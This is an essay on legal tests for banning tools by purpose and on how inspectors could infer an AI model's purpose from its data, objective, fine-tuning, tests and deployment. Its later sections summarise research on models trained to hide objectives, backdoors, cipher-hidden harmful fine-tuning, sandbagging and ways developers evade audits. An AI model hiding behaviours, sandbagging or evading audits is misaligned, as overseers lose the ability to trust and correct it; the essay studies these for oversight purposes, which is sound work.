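### Four ways to describe a banned tool

Drafters usually choose among four phrases. A thing is "specifically designed" for a use if someone gave it features for that use, even if it has other uses. "Primarily designed" requires the banned use to be the main one. "Made or adapted for" also covers a person who alters someone else's lawful product. "Capable of" covers anything that could be put to the banned use, whatever its design.

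The table applies the phrases to a ban on programs for breaking into computers without permission.

| Program | Specifically designed | Primarily designed | Made or adapted for | Capable of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program that locks a victim's files and demands a ransom | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Photo editor with a hidden part that steals passwords | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Password cracker written for security testers | No | No | No | Yes |
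| General-purpose model | No | No | No | Yes |
| The same model after a gang fine-tunes it for break-ins | Arguable | Arguable | Yes | Yes |

"Specifically" can cover more than "primarily", as the photo editor shows, even though it sounds stricter. It is arguable whether the first two phrases cover the gang's model, because the gang designed only the last small step and its lawyer could say the original developer had designed the model for general use. "Capable of" would ban every laptop unless the law added exceptions.

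### Lasers that blind by design or by accident

The 1995 Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons uses the first phrase. It bans using or transferring these weapons, whether permanent blinding is their only combat function or one of several. Article 3 excludes blinding that is an "incidental or collateral effect" of the legitimate military use of lasers, including lasers aimed at optical equipment.

Armies wanted this allowance because they use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and many of these can damage an eye. An inspector can sometimes tell from the hardware whether a laser was designed to blind. The front of the eye absorbs infrared light at a wavelength of about 1.5 micrometres before it reaches the retina, so an engineer who only wants to measure distance can choose that wavelength. Marketing can be even clearer evidence of purpose. In 1995 the Chinese arms company Norinco was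 advertising a portable laser, the ZM-87, as able to injure the eyes of enemy soldiers.

The allowance's weak point is that a maker can foresee an injury and still call it incidental. A laser built to destroy gunsights will often injure the soldier looking through one, but if the injury is treated as incidental, the protocol requires only that the army take feasible precautions. If an AI ban had the same allowance, a laboratory could describe ASI as an incidental result of building a better assistant.

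### Pipes, scales and the shop that sells them

American drug law shows how courts handle objects with innocent uses. In Posters 'N' Things v. United States (1994), federal prosecutors had charged an Iowa shop and its owner, Lana Acty, with selling drug paraphernalia. Police had seized pipes, scales and powders for diluting drugs. The statute covered equipment "primarily intended or designed for use" with illegal drugs, and the Supreme Court had to decide whose intention "primarily intended" referred to.

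The court gave the two verbs different meanings. An item is "designed" for drug use because of features its manufacturer gave it, such as a pipe made for smoking crack. It is "primarily intended" for drug use if customers in general are likely to use it that way, whatever the seller hopes. The court relied on factors listed in the statute, none of which requires evidence of what the seller was thinking. They include the instructions supplied with the item, its advertising, how the shop displays it, its share of the shop's sales and its legitimate uses in the community.

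Under this approach, the same scales can be lawful in a kitchen shop and unlawful beside a rack of crack pipes. The general purpose criterion treats chlorine in much the same way. The court classified the goods by their objective purpose, but it also required prosecutors to prove that the seller knew customers were likely to use them with illegal drugs.

That division would suit an AI offence. A judge could classify a model from its features and advertising, and then ask whether the accused employee knew what the model was for.

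### Hacking tools and the testers who need them

Security software is a closer comparison, because testers and criminals often run the same programs. Article 6 of the Council of Europe's 2001 Budapest Convention on Cybercrime requires countries to criminalise making, selling or distributing a program "designed or adapted primarily" for computer crimes, if the person also intends it to be used to commit such a crime.

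The convention's explanatory report describes how the negotiators settled on "primarily". They thought a ban on tools designed exclusively for crime would be almost impossible to enforce, because a defendant could nearly always point to some lawful use. A ban on every tool that criminals use would have made liability depend entirely on intent. Under the compromise wording, the ban normally excludes dual-use programs. The article also states that it does not create liability for authorised testing or for protecting a computer system.

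Germany implemented the article in 2007 with shorter wording that covered programs "whose purpose" is to commit certain computer crimes. It omitted "primarily" and the exclusion for authorised testing. Security professionals feared that the law would cover their ordinary tools, and several people, including the head of a security firm and a computer science professor, challenged it in the Federal Constitutional Court.

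In May 2009 the court declined to hear their complaints because it found that the law did not threaten their work. It held that the law covered a program only if someone had developed or altered it intending it to be used for crimes, not merely because it could be used for them. That intention had to be visible from outside, either in the program itself or in a sales campaign clearly aimed at illegal users. A tester who obtained real malware to check a client's defences was also safe, because the tester was not preparing a crime.

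Under the ruling, the security contractor's model that writes working attacks would be lawful if the contractor's documents and sales were those of an honest testing firm. The ruling would also help careful criminals, because an investigator would find much less evidence against a gang that copied the honest firm's manual and never advertised. The German formula still requires an intention, which a court has to infer from what the developer left in public.

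### "Intended purpose" in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act relies on a similar idea. Article 3(12) defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, as specified in the instructions, sales materials, public statements and technical documents. The provider is usually the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. Most of the Act's heavier duties depend on this definition. For example, a system intended for ranking job applicants is high-risk, so its provider must manage risks, keep records and arrange human oversight, while the provider of a spam filter has none of these duties.

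This works well for a product with one use, but it lets the provider write most of the evidence of its purpose. A company could leave recruitment out of its manual while knowing that employers use the product for it. The Act partly deals with this by making providers plan for reasonably foreseeable misuse, but that duty applies only if the system is already high-risk.

General-purpose models were much harder to fit into the scheme. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while governments and the European Parliament were still working on the text. ChatGPT could rank job applicants, mark essays and give medical advice, but OpenAI offered it as a general assistant. It would therefore escape the high-risk rules if only stated purposes counted, but counting every possible use would require OpenAI to meet the rules for all of them at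 once.

Legislators responded in two ways. First, a company that gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose becomes the provider of a high-risk system, so a recruitment firm that sells a chatbot for ranking applicants takes on a provider's duties. Second, the Act has a separate chapter for the general-purpose models on which such systems are built. It defines these models by their "significant generality" and their ability to do a wide range of tasks. The developer must document the model, inform companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

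Developers of the most powerful models have further duties, including safety testing and reporting serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, although the developer can argue otherwise. An assistant trained with 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP would exceed this threshold, whatever purpose its developer gave in the manual. For these models, legislators used generality and a compute threshold instead of intended purpose.

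The rules based on purpose are also taking effect later than the duties on general-purpose models, which began in August 2025. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the main high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

### Britain's offences on abusive image tools

Britain has begun to create criminal offences that cover AI tools directly. Criminals have fine-tuned ordinary image models to produce sexual images of children, sometimes of a particular child. According to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet, the images were already illegal to make or possess, but the fine-tuned models were not. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that tracks such material, found one web page linking to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims.

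Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence in England and Wales to make or adapt a thing "for use for creating" these images, or for helping someone to create them. Possessing or supplying such a thing is also a crime. A "thing" includes a program, digital information and a service, so the term covers model weights. The maximum sentence is five years. The offence was not yet in force in late August 2026.

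The word "adapt" matters most here, because the offender usually starts with a lawful model. According to the factsheet, the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". The section has no express exemption for them, so this assurance depends on the words "for use for". A general image model that could produce such an image is not, on a natural reading, made for that use. Developers still face some risk, because the defence of not knowing what a tool was and having no cause to suspect is available to people who possess or supply it, but not to those who make or adapt it.

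Testing is awkward under this offence because a company may have to try to produce illegal images to find out whether its safeguards work. *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies* (Hanson, 2025) explains the government's answer, section 111, which lets ministers create defences for people they authorise to test technology. The power has been in force since 29 June 2026, but it protects nobody until ministers make the regulations and authorise the tester. Under the Budapest Convention, security testers need only the permission of the system's owner. Requiring an official's approval makes sense for illegal images of this kind, because almost nobody has a good reason to possess them.

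Section 99, in force since 29 June 2026, creates a separate offence of making, adapting or supplying a tool for "nudification", which means making fake intimate images of people from ordinary photographs. The maximum sentence is three years in prison. Here Parliament wrote the objective test into the law, so a tool is for this use if "a reasonable person", considering all the circumstances, would think so. An app called "undress anyone" is therefore covered, even if its owner says he built it for fashion designers.

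The accused has a defence if they prove that they took all reasonable steps to prevent the tool's use without the depicted person's consent. This could protect a business that makes images for adult performers and checks their identities. But section 99 is not among the offences for which ministers can create a testing defence. A researcher who only tries out a suspect tool probably doesn't need one, since possession is not a crime under that section. A researcher who fine-tunes a model to see how easily it becomes a nudifier would have to rely on the reasonable-steps defence, or on a separate defence for work done to prevent or investigate crime.

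### The EU's ban on nudification systems

The EU's ban on AI nudification took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The Commission had not proposed the ban, but the Council and the Parliament each added a version in March 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). Earlier that year, users of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, had generated thousands of nude images of people, including minors (The Brussels Times, *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect*, 2026). Grok is a general assistant, so a ban limited to tools intended for nudification would probably not have covered it.

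The new rules cover child sexual abuse material and realistic intimate images, video and audio of an identifiable person made without explicit consent. A company may not put a system on the market or into service if its intended purpose is to produce this content. The ban also applies if the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and its design, training or functions make the content "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification.

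The European Union's explanatory text lists possible safeguards, such as removing certain images from the training data, training the model to refuse and filtering its output. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the content or make it sufficiently unlikely. The company must also respond when people report misuse. The text adds that the ban should not stop companies from developing the technical ability to generate images. For child abuse material, it allows for adversarial testing where national law provides a defence.

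An organisation that uses an AI system is judged by its own purpose. A newspaper does not breach the Act by illustrating a recipe with a poorly protected image model, or by producing a prohibited image by accident. But if an employee gets round the safeguards to digitally undress a colleague, the organisation can be in breach. The Act excludes personal, non-professional use, so a person who does the same at home is left to criminal law.

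The penalty can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). Enforcement has started unevenly. In the week before the ban, 81 members of the European Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper enforcement framework. The Commission is consulting on guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

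Some of the harm also comes from people who never sell an AI system. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched about 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 22 members on "gateway" pages, which put a politician's portrait or biography beside a link to AI generation tools. They want the ban to cover these pages and the misuse of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Misuse of open-weight models is the harder gap to close, because a developer can't filter the output of a model running on someone else's computer, and that person may be able to train the refusals out of it. How far the original developer is responsible will depend on whether this retraining counts as a "significant technical modification".

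### Narrow products and general-purpose models

The Budapest formula together with the American list of factors is probably the best test for a narrow AI product, because a judge can compare the product's few functions with what its developer says it is for. A drug company's toxicity model should pass easily if its manual explains how to discard dangerous molecules. If the company added a function that ranked molecules by how well they would kill in an enclosed space, and offered it to buyers with no interest in medicine, a judge could infer the purpose without seeing the company's private emails. A vulnerability finder is harder to judge because the honest and criminal versions may have identical functions, so a judge would have to rely on who the customers are and how the product is advertised.

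A general-purpose model would almost never count as "specifically designed" or "primarily designed" for a banned purpose, but it would almost always count as "capable of" serving one. These tests therefore can't distinguish a responsible developer from a reckless one. The manual is little help either, since it truthfully describes an assistant for nearly everything. The phrase "adapted for" becomes useful only after someone has changed the model for a particular job.

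The EU's test of foreseeable output does distinguish between developers, because it asks what a general model readily produces and what its developer did about it. Strictly, that is a test of care and not of purpose. It could still support the specimen clause's bans on weapons design and hacking:

> A model counts as made for a purpose in paragraph 2(a) or 2(b) if:
> (a) a reasonable person would conclude from its functions, instructions, marketing and customers that someone made or adapted it mainly for that purpose; or
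> (b) its developer releases it although it foreseeably and repeatedly serves that purpose without significant modification, and the developer has not taken reasonable steps to prevent this.

Under (b), the developer of a commercial assistant would have to stop it from planning break-ins for strangers, but could let vetted security testers use that ability. A developer that published the weights would find this much harder, and might have to leave some abilities out of the model.

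This wording would do almost nothing about ASI. It applies when a developer releases a model, but a laboratory could build ASI and keep it for its own use. Filtering out particular kinds of output wouldn't remove the danger either. ControlAI's draft avoids part of the difficulty because its phrase "designed to develop" describes activities, so a court could look at a laboratory's research plans, budgets and public announcements. A company that had told investors it was building superintelligence would struggle to deny that purpose, but if it had promised them only a better assistant, the court would have to rely on the model itself and whatever inspectors could learn from its training.

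## What an AI model's design reveals about its purpose

After reading a laboratory's manuals and advertisements, inspectors can examine the model and the records of how its developer made it. These could help them work out what the model can do, what its developer trained it to do, and what its owner intends to do with it.

People easily confuse a model's capabilities, its training target and its owner's intention. Suppose a model can break into a bank's network. It may have acquired that capability from general training on computer code. If the developer rewarded the model for each successful break-in, breaking in was also its training target. Even then, the owner might intend to use the model only to test banks that had requested a test. A purpose-based ban depends mostly on the owner's intention, but a model's design is better evidence of its capabilities and training target than of that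 intention.

### One reversed function

An experiment by Fabio Urbina and colleagues at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals showed that an AI system used to propose possible medicines could also propose chemical weapons. The organisers of a Swiss arms control conference had invited the company to talk about how people might misuse its technology. The system normally gave a molecule a lower score if it seemed likely to be toxic. To prepare for the talk, the team reversed this one function so that toxicity raised the score, as King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) explains. In under six hours, on the company's own server, the system generated about 40,000 molecules that met the team's threshold, according to *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, a slide presentation by the company's chief executive,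 Sean Ekins. They included VX, one of the deadliest known nerve agents.

An inspector would have learned nothing from the system's architecture, the arrangement of its parts, because the team had not changed it. But the scoring goal showed almost exactly what the system was now looking for. The system's capability had probably changed much less than its goal, since it already had to recognise toxic molecules to avoid them.

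But the team wanted to warn other scientists, and an inspector who saw only the reversed scoring goal might have concluded that they were designing weapons. The evidence of their intent was all outside the system, in the invitation, the talk and the article they published in 2022. They made none of the molecules. As the review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* points out, the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect such a system, not that the molecules it suggested were toxic. Because the scoring goal is so easy to change, a harmless one on the day of an inspection is weak evidence of what the company will do a week later.

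### Training data, and proof that the list is true

Training data is evidence of what a model can do, and occasionally of what it is for. The dataset of American destroyer parts that Gupta and Reddie describe has few civilian uses. Most data is harder to interpret. Drug developers routinely train models on public toxicity databases to catch damage to the liver or heart early, as *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* describes, so an inspector should expect to find a large file of poisons at an honest company. Biological data can be just as ambiguous. According to *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, a model that designs antibodies against influenza could also help someone improve the way a virus attaches to human cells. The data behind a general-purpose model usually includes a large part of the public internet, so it covers almost every subject.

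The inspector would need a list of the data and some assurance that the list is complete, because examining the finished model isn't enough. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) notes that statistical tests on a model can't reliably confirm or rule out that its developer used a particular record.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) was an early attempt to solve this problem. The developer gives the inspector the training data, the code and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training. For a short time after training on a piece of data, a model predicts that data better than other data. For each stretch of training, the inspector checks whether the next checkpoint shows this effect on the data that the developer declared. If it doesn't, the developer probably used different data.

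Choi and colleagues tried this mainly on GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters. They tested 1 per cent of the data, so their new checks needed only about 1.3 per cent as much computation as the original training. The checks caught several kinds of forgery, including checkpoints that no real training had produced. But a memory test works only on data the inspector has, so it can't find data the developer left off the list. The inspector can repeat a stretch of training and see whether the result matches, but a developer who added a modest amount of data to only a few stretches would probably avoid detection. This is a serious gap for a purpose-based ban, because a developer with a secret purpose is more likely to hide data than to invent it. The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts.

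The later paper *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) narrows the gap by having the developer's computers record every update to the model during training. Each record contains compact fingerprints of the data and of the model before and after the update. It also links to the previous record, so the developer can't change a record later without being detected. The system also repeats a random sample of the updates to check them. Repeating only 1 per cent caught added, removed and substituted data almost every time, as long as enough data was changed to corrupt the model. Training took at most 19 per cent longer.

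This is a large improvement, but the largest model tested had 2 billion parameters, a hundredth of the size of a 200-billion-parameter commercial assistant. The practical version also assumes that the developer can't tamper with a protected program running on the developer's own machines. That may be reasonable for a university, but an agreement between rival governments could not rely on it. The recording also has to start before training, so the method can't be used on models that already exist.

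Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually avoid some of these problems. These cryptographic proofs show that a statement is true without disclosing the information behind it, so a company could prove it had used only permitted data while keeping the data secret. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the existing systems as prototypes, and proofs of training as substantially harder than proofs that a model produced a given output.

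### The objective

The objective, the score that training is meant to improve, is the best evidence of a model's training target. Inspectors can identify it from the training code if they can confirm that the developer ran that code. The important part may be a single line, so an agreement should require developers to keep a dated copy of every version of the code.

A training objective that suggests a harmful purpose can still have an innocent explanation, as it did in the Urbina experiment. More often, the objective reveals nothing about the model's purpose. In the first and usually longest part of its training, a language model learns to predict the next fragment of text, whether its owner wants a tutor or a tool for fraud. The rewards used later in training are more informative, but the developer may produce them with another AI model that grades the answers. The inspector then has to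 find out which answers the grader scores highly.

Without the training code, an inspector has to infer the objective from the model. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether this was possible by training a model to exploit flaws in automated graders and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams unaware of the hidden objective then investigated the model, and three of them found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). The successful teams could examine the model's parameters and training data, while the fourth could only converse with it. This suggests that access matters a great deal, though four teams and one model are not much evidence.

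Sheshadri and colleagues applied the same idea on a larger scale. They made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained each model not to admit to its behaviour. An AI investigator then examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It identified the hidden behaviour in 35.5 per cent of attempts using only ordinary conversation, and in 58.0 per cent with the best tool, which had another AI model write many varied openings for the model being examined to continue. The scoring was lenient, because an attempt counted as a success if any of the investigator's ten guesses was right.

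Tools for examining the inside of the models did worse than the best conversational tools, and sometimes worse than plain conversation. This seems to conflict with the result of the four-team game, but the successful teams there may have gained more from the training data than from the rest of their access, and the AI investigator never saw any training data. Success also depended heavily on how the developers had hidden the behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, the success rate was 51.3 per cent for the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent for the hardest. An inspector's failure to find hidden behaviour is therefore only weak evidence that a model has none.

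### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can reveal more about a model's purpose than the original training, because someone has chosen what to teach a model that already does many things. An inspector needs both the original model and the fine-tuned one to see what changed, and preferably the new training data as well.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that narrow fine-tuning often affects how a model processes unrelated text. They gave the original and fine-tuned versions the same 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and compared their activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes as it processes text. They averaged the differences over the first few word fragments and translated the result into words. For a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking cakes, the words included "culinary", although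 the web text was unrelated to cooking.

In tests on 33 fine-tuned models, an AI investigator that had information about the traces left by fine-tuning, and could put five questions to each model, identified the broad subject of the fine-tuning for 91 per cent of them. The best investigator without this information identified it for 39 per cent, even with 50 questions. But the traces became much weaker when the training data included one unrelated text for every ten relevant ones, and with equal amounts the investigators generally failed. Mixing in unrelated texts is therefore an easy way to hide a purpose, although it sometimes made the models learn the intended material less well. Developers also do it for an innocent reason, to keep a model from losing its existing skills. The broad training that turns a language model into a chatbot left few traces or none, so the method is least useful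 for general-purpose models.

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) overcame part of this weakness. It compared the scores that the two versions gave to every possible next word, rather than looking inside the models, and listed the words whose scores had risen most often. The method still worked when there was twice as much unrelated data as relevant data. It also needs less access, because a developer could provide the scores without handing over the parameters. On models with planted biases, however, a single pass found words related to only about a third of the biases.

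Some AI companies let customers fine-tune models on the company's own servers, so these companies can see the training data and the model before and after fine-tuning. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, gave an AI auditor this kind of access to eight harmful fine-tuned models and five harmless ones. In one of the harmful datasets, the customer had hidden the dangerous material in a cipher. The auditor worked out the cipher from a few examples and used it to ask both versions of the model how to make a bomb. The original model could not interpret the question, but the fine-tuned one answered it.

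The auditor caught the harmful models 56.2 per cent of the time when it had all its tools and the threshold was set so that it wrongly flagged a harmless model in 1 per cent of audits. It caught 23.1 per cent with the data alone, and only 1.4 per cent by questioning the two versions alone. It missed so many partly because harmful and harmless data can look alike. For example, both groups included insecure computer code. Training on one of the harmful datasets of such code made the model behave badly in general, but training on a harmless one, where the examples were for teaching, did not.

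An inspector can also compare the change in a model with what the owner says the change is for, much as a chemical inspector compares a stock of chlorine with a town's needs. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) tested this on a small model that writes computer code. Some versions contained a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a secret phrase, which made the code send its requests to the wrong internet address. An AI reviewer read a one-page summary of how the parameters had changed and a short brief on what the fine-tuning was for. It flagged 40 of 47 versions with the backdoor and only 7 of 320 clean ones. When Bulut rewrote the brief to say that the owner wanted the new address, the reviewer flagged only 1 of the same 47.

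The general purpose criterion works in the same way, so a developer can get a forbidden change approved by writing a false brief that covers it, if the reviewer trusts the brief. In Bulut's experiment the brief was always correct, but an inspector would have to check a developer's brief against contracts, budgets and what the staff say.

Inspectors who read a model's parameters without running it can miss every backdoor. Developers often fine-tune a model by training an adapter, a small set of extra parameters, while leaving the original parameters unchanged. Bulut's reviewer examined the parameters of 48 adapters that had backdoors and identified none of them. When it could see how the outputs changed on a few ordinary tasks, it identified 41. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), OpenAI's Astra model tried to tell which of two adapters contained a backdoor by reading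 only their parameters. It was right 13 times out of 32 on one setting and 17 out of 32 on a higher one, no better than guessing. An agreement should therefore let inspectors run a model as well as read its parameters.

### Connected tools

A model can do more harm when its owner connects it to other software or equipment. The connections show what the owner wants it to act on. If a molecule generator is connected to an automated laboratory, the laboratory can make the molecules it suggests. A hacking model with a network connection can attack a real company. To examine these connections, inspectors need the software around the model, the permissions on its accounts and the logs of what it did.

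Each connection usually has an ordinary reason. Drug companies automate their laboratories to save time, and security testers have to reach the networks they test. Inspectors would therefore get better evidence of a model's purpose from what it sent through the connection than from the connection itself. If the model consistently sent the laboratory the most poisonous molecules on its list, the company would have to explain why. Its staff could also disconnect the laboratory before an inspection, so inspectors would need logs that the staff could not edit.

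### Safeguards that someone has removed or added

Most commercial models refuse some dangerous requests. If an owner has trained the refusals out, the inspector has evidence that the owner wanted something the ordinary model would not provide. But researchers also use models without refusals. Sheshadri and colleagues used a "helpful-only" version of Anthropic's Claude to write many of the conversations that trained the hidden behaviours into their models. The inspector would need to compare the owner's model with the ordinary version to confirm that someone removed the refusals, and to read the project's records to find out why.

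Adding a safeguard counts slightly in a developer's favour. *HybridMolGen*, a system for designing drugs, includes compulsory toxicity filters because its developers recognised that the same method could produce poisons. This is good evidence that they thought about misuse and wanted to prevent it. But a filter has to identify toxic molecules, so it gives the system part of what it would need to search for them. A later owner could also remove the filter.

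Developers sometimes try to make a model forget dangerous knowledge instead of training it to refuse to share it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) found that a few steps of further training can bring back what the model had apparently lost. A model that fails a test for a dangerous capability may therefore still be close to having it. This doesn't mean its developer is dishonest, since many developers overestimate their safeguards.

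### What the developer tests for

An evaluation suite is the set of tests that a developer runs on a model. Developers tend to test what they care about, so a chatbot company would need to explain why it measured every week how well its model designed nerve agents. It could give a good reason, which is that it can't know whether its model is dangerous without testing it, so an honest developer and a weapons programme might use exactly the same questions.

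An honest developer and a weapons programme differ in how they respond to test results. If the score rises, the developer adds safeguards or delays the release, while the weapons programme keeps the new version and tries to raise the score again. To tell them apart, an inspector would need to see the tests, the results over several months, and the decisions that followed.

The scores may also be too low because a model is deliberately performing badly, a practice called sandbagging. In an exercise run mainly by Britain's AI Security Institute, one team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged on certain tests, and another team had to say which models were sandbagging. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) report in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that the second team classified only one of the five correctly after 160 hours of work. It wrongly identified all three of the other models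 as sandbagging. The first team had given those three odd habits, such as using double negatives, to confuse the investigators.

In a second round the investigators could train the models, but they still classified only two correctly. Training on a single correct answer to a test question did restore the full performance of the sandbagging models. However, the honest models sometimes improved as well, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. For inspectors, this method is much better at measuring what a model can do than at showing whether its owner tried to deceive them.

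### Where the model runs and who uses it

The deployment setting covers who uses a model, on which computers and for which customers. It is usually the best evidence of the owner's intention, although it is not strictly part of the model's design. Inspectors need customer lists, contracts and records of use to examine it. A model on a private computer with no outside connection will have fewer of these records. Its owner may have isolated it to hide something or, in the case of a hospital, to protect patients' privacy.

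People can also provide evidence that isn't stored on any computer. Scher and colleagues would enforce their restrictions on research partly through interviews and whistleblowers. An engineer who knows why managers changed a reward can quickly explain what months of studying the model's parameters might not reveal. She may also lie or have a grudge, so inspectors should check her account against the dated records.

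### The drug company and the security contractor

The table shows how an inspector might interpret each kind of evidence about the drug company's toxicity model and the security contractor's vulnerability finder.

| Evidence | Drug company | Security contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Known poisons are normal | Malware and records of past attacks are normal |
| Objective | A reward for toxicity to people is highly suspicious | A reward for working attacks is normal |
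| Fine-tuning | Narrow training on nerve agents needs a protective or research purpose | Training on one organisation's systems needs that organisation's consent |
| Connected tools | Equipment that makes the most toxic candidates is highly suspicious | Access to live networks is normal if their owners have agreed |
| Safeguards | Removing a toxicity filter needs a documented reason | Removing refusals is normal |
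| Tests | Toxicity scores that staff try to raise are suspicious | Break-in rates that staff try to raise are normal |
| Deployment | Buyers with no interest in medicine are suspicious | Attacks on systems whose owners have not agreed are highly suspicious |

The inspector at the drug company should start with the model's objective. A legitimate toxicity model and one that searches for poisons may have the same architecture and much the same data, but drug development almost never requires maximising toxicity to patients. Some cancer drugs are meant to kill tumour cells, so the inspector must check whether the objective rewards killing those cells or harming people. If it rewards harming people, the company should have to produce the kind of evidence that Urbina's team had, such as a dated plan, a limited run and someone outside the company who knew about it. Even then, the inspector could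 be fairly sure only of what the system was looking for, because a weapons programme could also arrange such evidence, for example by giving a talk about the work.

An inspector can learn almost nothing about the contractor's purpose from the model's objective, because honest and criminal firms both want attacks that work. Even a perfect audit of the parameters would show only that the model is good at breaking into computers, which the contractor already advertises. The inspector would learn more by going through the list of systems the model has attacked and asking for each owner's written consent. One attack on a hospital that had never heard of the contractor would be stronger evidence of a criminal purpose than anything in the model, unless the model had gone beyond its instructions, as some AI agents did in the summer of 2026. To check for that, the inspector would next read the instructions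 the contractor gave it.

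## What happens when purpose cannot be observed

Inspectors often have to interpret evidence that fits more than one purpose, such as a capable model, a large stock of chips and a plausible explanation. Probability theory offers a way to measure how much they can learn from it. A finding points to a prohibited purpose only if inspectors are likelier to make it at a prohibited programme than at a lawful one. Bayes' rule expresses this in odds:

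> odds after the finding = odds before it × P(finding if prohibited) / P(finding if lawful)

P stands for probability, and statisticians call the fraction the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 8 multiplies the odds of a prohibited purpose by eight, while a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

### What one inspection is worth

Take an invented example. A country has 200 large AI programmes, and 4 of them have a prohibited purpose. Inspectors visit all 200. Their checks flag 80 per cent of the prohibited programmes and, by mistake, 10 per cent of the lawful ones. On average, the results look like this:

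| | Prohibited | Lawful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 3.2 | 19.6 | 22.8 |
| Not flagged | 0.8 | 176.4 | 177.2 |
| Total | 4 | 196 | 200 |

The inspectors flag about 23 programmes, but only 14 per cent of those are violators. A flag still raises the chance of a violation from 2 per cent to 14, and a clean result lowers it to less than half a per cent. Inspectors can use these results to decide where to look next, but a flag is far too weak to justify a public accusation.

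Suppose a government wants to be 90 per cent sure before it accuses anyone. The starting odds of a violation are 4 to 196, or 1 to 49, and 90 per cent certainty means odds of 9 to 1. The evidence would have to be 9 × 49 = 441 times as likely under a prohibited purpose as under a lawful one, but a flag is only eight times as likely. Flags from three independent inspections would be enough, because 8 × 8 × 8 = 512, but only about half of the violators would be flagged all three times. It would also be hard to keep the inspections independent, since a cover story that fools one team will probably fool the next.

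Inspectors do much better when they already have reason to suspect a violation. If a defector's account makes a violation as likely as not, a single flag raises the chance to 89 per cent. This favours challenge inspections over routine visits to everyone, as long as someone has the information to request one.

The hardest case is a prohibited programme that looks exactly like a lawful one. A company that wants a better assistant and a company that wants ASI might buy the same chips, collect the same data and run the same tests. Every finding is then equally likely at both, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the chance of a violation stays at 2 per cent after the inspection. Better audits of the model would not help, because the difference is in what the companies intend, not in the model. Putting the burden of proof on the developer would change who loses such a case, but inspectors would know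 no more than before.

Violators can also deliberately bring the ratio closer to 1 by imitating lawful programmes. If this cut their flag rate from 80 per cent to 20 per cent, a flagged programme would have only a 4 per cent chance of being a violator.

### Purposes that change, and purposes that coexist

Even a perfect inspection can show only what a programme was doing on the day of the visit. A factory that switches from pesticide to nerve agent needs different ingredients and leaves different residues, but the owner of a general-purpose model can change its purpose simply by deciding to, which leaves no physical trace. If 1 per cent of the lawful programmes in the example turned to a prohibited purpose each year, about two would do so before the next annual visit. Continuous monitoring would catch them only if the new purpose changed something that inspectors were monitoring.

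Old evidence can also make a government look guilty after it has stopped, as apparently happened when the State Department accused Iran in 2005.

The example also assumes that each programme has a single purpose. In a real AI company, the sales staff may want a better assistant, the research director may want ASI, and a defence ministry that pays for some of the chips may want a hacking tool. Each could describe their own purpose truthfully, so proving that the lawful purpose is real does little to rule out another. Invoices and satisfied customers show that the assistant is a genuine product, but a company using the profits to pursue ASI would have them too.

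In such cases, an agreement should ask whether a prohibited purpose made a material difference to what the organisation did. The simplest rules work badly. Counting only the main purpose would let a vaccine institute put a tenth of its staff on germ weapons, while counting any purpose could put a company in breach because one of its founders hoped to build ASI some day. Under the material difference test, inspectors could look for staff, chips and training runs that the lawful product did not need. They would find the vaccine institute's weapons team this way, but the test would not help with a single training run that served both aims equally well, because the lawful product would have needed the whole run.

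### The secrets that inspectors would see

Closer access would give inspectors better evidence, but it would also reveal information unrelated to a violation. An inspector who reads a laboratory's research plans to find out whether it is trying to build ASI will also learn its best training methods. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how this tradeoff has affected arms control.

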